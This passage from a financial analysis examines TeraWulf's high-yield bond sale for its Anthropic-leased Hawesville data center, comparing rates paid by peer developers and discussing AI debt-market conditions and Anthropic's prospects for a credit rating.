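Hawesville's lease is twice as long as the Fluidstack leases at Lake Mariner, so it can support more borrowing. But Abernathy has the longest tenant commitment of the three sites and the least debt.

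### Has the sale started?

A bond sale like this usually takes a few days. The borrower announces the bonds, its banks suggest an interest rate and collect orders, and then the borrower and the banks set the final rate. The buyers pay a week or two later.

The most specific account of the launch is *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), published by Ad Valorem, an investment site that labels its articles as AI-generated. It reports that TeraWulf put about $5.25 billion of five-year bonds up for sale on 7 December. But it also describes TeraWulf as still preparing the bond, and the Bloomberg headline it cites calls the bonds "on deck", or next in line.

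A Korean summary of Bloomberg's reporting supports part of this. 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] AI 데이터센터 업체들 하이일드 본드 시장 복귀*, named TeraWulf and its Hawesville site alongside Applied Digital in an article about developers returning to the high-yield market. So by 8 December TeraWulf had very likely launched the sale or was about to. The $5.25 billion figure and the five-year term are less certain because they come only from Ad Valorem.

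None of these accounts includes a credit rating or an interest rate, and Faisal wrote on 4 December that neither had been set. The bonds are described as high-yield, which implies that TeraWulf expects a rating below investment grade. Its Lake Mariner bonds received such a rating before Google's backstop there took effect.

A project of this size can receive an investment-grade rating. Hut 8 (2026) announced in June that it had sold $4.25 billion of investment-grade bonds for its Beacon Point data center.

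#### What would be left to repay in 2031

If the bonds last five years, they will fall due around December 2031, when the whole campus should have been open for about three and a half years. If TeraWulf borrowed $5.25 billion at 7%, kept 85% of the rent after running costs, and used all its spare cash to pay down the debt, it would still owe about $3.6 billion when the bonds fell due, assuming flat rent of $950 million a year. If the rent instead started at $707 million and rose 3% a year, it would owe about $4.3 billion.

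Most of the debt would therefore depend on new lenders in 2031, when Anthropic's lease would have about 16 years left.

### What the bonds might cost

At 7%, interest on $5 billion would be $350 million a year, or about 37% of the average annual rent. Each additional percentage point would cost another $50 million a year, or about 5% of that rent. A higher rate would also leave less money to cover construction problems.

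Fleury told the Financial Times that it was too early to discuss pricing, but that initial feedback from investors had been positive. He noted that TeraWulf's first project bond yielded about 7%, apparently meaning the return to a buyer at the current market price. The bond pays 7.75% on its face value, so a 7% yield means that investors now pay roughly $1,025 for each $1,000 of face value.

That yield is a useful starting point because the bond has the same parent company and guarantor, and a similar purpose. But Lake Mariner is already partly open, while workers at Hawesville have only started on the foundations, so investors will probably want more than 7% for the extra construction risk.

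In June 2026, Cipher sold $810 million of high-yield bonds at 6.25% to build its Stingray data center in West Texas, which Amazon has leased for 15 years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*). Like TeraWulf, Cipher is a small company, so the low rate is probably due largely to having Amazon as the tenant. Amazon's credit backs the rent for the whole lease, whereas Google could stop backing Hawesville in 2028.

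The same month, Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a data center that CoreWeave will use. It had paid 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). Both bonds had the same borrower and tenant, though they could differ in other ways. A three-point difference on $5 billion would change annual interest by $150 million, so when TeraWulf sells its bonds could matter as much as Google's backstop.

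The most recent rate was higher, at 8.75%. The bitcoin miner MARA sold $185 million of notes at that rate in November 2026, and buyers paid 99% of face value, according to CoinLab's *MARA prices $185M Long Ridge bond offering at 8.75%* (2026). The sale was small and connected with buying a power business, so it is a poor comparison for Hawesville, but it suggests that a weaker borrower was paying well above June's rates.

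The table applies these rates to $5 billion of bonds. The last column uses the earlier estimate that Hawesville would have $601 million left after running costs in its first full year if the rent rises by 3% a year.

| Rate | Who paid it | Yearly interest on $5 billion | Share of average rent | First-year cash divided by interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | Cipher, June 2026 | $313 million | 33% | 1.9 |
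| 7% | Applied Digital, June 2026 | $350 million | 37% | 1.7 |
| 7.75% | TeraWulf, October 2025 | $388 million | 41% | 1.6 |
| 8.75% | MARA, November 2026 | $438 million | 46% | 1.4 |
| 10% | Applied Digital, November 2025 | $500 million | 53% | 1.2 |

Hawesville could pay its interest at any of these rates once the campus is full. At 10%, though, it would have little cash left to repay principal, and if the first year's cash fell by about 17%, it could not cover the interest. A rate between 7% and 8.75% seems most likely. Cipher's 6.25% looks unattainable because Google's support starts later and the market is weaker.

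### The market for AI debt

TeraWulf is trying to sell its largest bond just after a pause in such sales. Hwang reported that no data-center developer had sold high-yield bonds for about two months before December.

By contrast, companies around the world had raised about $335 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by early July, more than twice as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited by 金融界. This included debt from large, well-rated borrowers such as Amazon. As late as 18 September, CleanSpark (2026), another company that moved from bitcoin mining into data centers, announced that it had priced $2.276 billion of secured notes.

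Investors had begun to lose interest in data-center stocks by then. The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026) attributed the change to fears about the dangers of AI and a possible slowdown in its development. Faisal reported that investors had also become more selective about AI debt, which was raising borrowing costs.

Banks were still willing to lend a developer more than $1 billion during the pause. On 23 November, Morgan Stanley provided a $1.125 billion loan to Core Scientific, another former miner, at 3.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing, according to CoinLab's *Core Scientific secures $1.125B loan for AI data centers* (2026). CoreWeave had paid 4.5 points above its benchmark on a $3.1 billion loan in May, but the companies are different, so the gap doesn't prove that loans became cheaper. Since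 a loan this large was still possible, TeraWulf's apparent decision to leave out the leveraged loan is a little surprising.

#### Two large sales at once

TeraWulf will have to compete for bond buyers. On 7 December, Applied Digital proposed $1.49 billion of secured notes for a 150 MW building in Boyce, Louisiana, on a campus leased to a subsidiary of Meta. Second Order by TKN (2026) pointed out in *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived* that the company had not set a rate and had warned that it might never complete the sale. If TeraWulf's sale is $5.25 billion, the two developers are asking the same group of investors for about $6.7 billion in total.

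Those investors can compare the projects directly, since both sets of notes would fall due in 2031 and pay for unfinished buildings. Applied Digital wants to borrow about $9.9 million per megawatt, compared with about $13.1 million at Hawesville. The figures cover different costs, because part of TeraWulf's money will go into power equipment and the Boyce notes will also repay a short-term loan. But a cautious buyer may prefer the smaller debt and a tenant backed by Meta. If Applied Digital sells its notes first, TeraWulf's buyers will be able to cite the final rate when they negotiate their own.

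The outlook for tenants was also getting worse. Ad Valorem reported that on the same day Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, cut its forecast of AI cloud companies' spending from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence blamed high interest rates, weak demand for high-yield debt, and delays with power, permits and testing.

Lower spending could hurt Hawesville if it means Anthropic or a replacement tenant will need less space. It could also help, because developers who can't borrow will build fewer competing data centers. The forecast is weak evidence that Anthropic will need fewer computers, because it covers companies such as CoreWeave and IREN, not Anthropic, and much of the cut reflects supply and financing problems.

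### Anthropic's listing and its credit rating

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. It raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to Faisal. That is more than four times the rent it will owe at Hawesville over 20 years. The Kentucky bonds are the first big debt sale connected with Anthropic since the listing.

The money from the listing should help Anthropic's case for an investment-grade rating. With the $131 billion it had earlier in the year, Anthropic probably now has more than $200 billion, nearly half of what it expects to pay for computing, infrastructure and leases by the end of 2030. The listing also didn't add any debt.

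Rating agencies will also look at whether Anthropic can meet those commitments from its own earnings. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, so an agency could wait for a longer record of profits before giving it a strong rating, however much cash the company holds.

TeraWulf expects that in 2028 Anthropic will have held the required rating for long enough. Blackstone has told investors that the rating may not come straight after the listing, which Faisal presents as a reason for caution. But the two views are compatible, because 2028 is more than a year after the listing. Anthropic could still meet TeraWulf's date if it had no rating in early 2027.

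Neither company is neutral. TeraWulf is selling bonds that look safer if investors expect Anthropic's credit to improve. Blackstone has helped finance Anthropic's chips, so it should know Anthropic's finances well, but it also has good reason not to promise its own investors a credit rating that might come late.

The News International reported that the bond sale relies on an expectation that Anthropic will soon get an investment-grade rating. A delay might not hurt bondholders, because once the campus is open, Google, which has stronger credit than Anthropic, would keep backing the rent until Anthropic qualified. TeraWulf would lose more, because it would have to wait longer to replace the bonds with cheaper debt.
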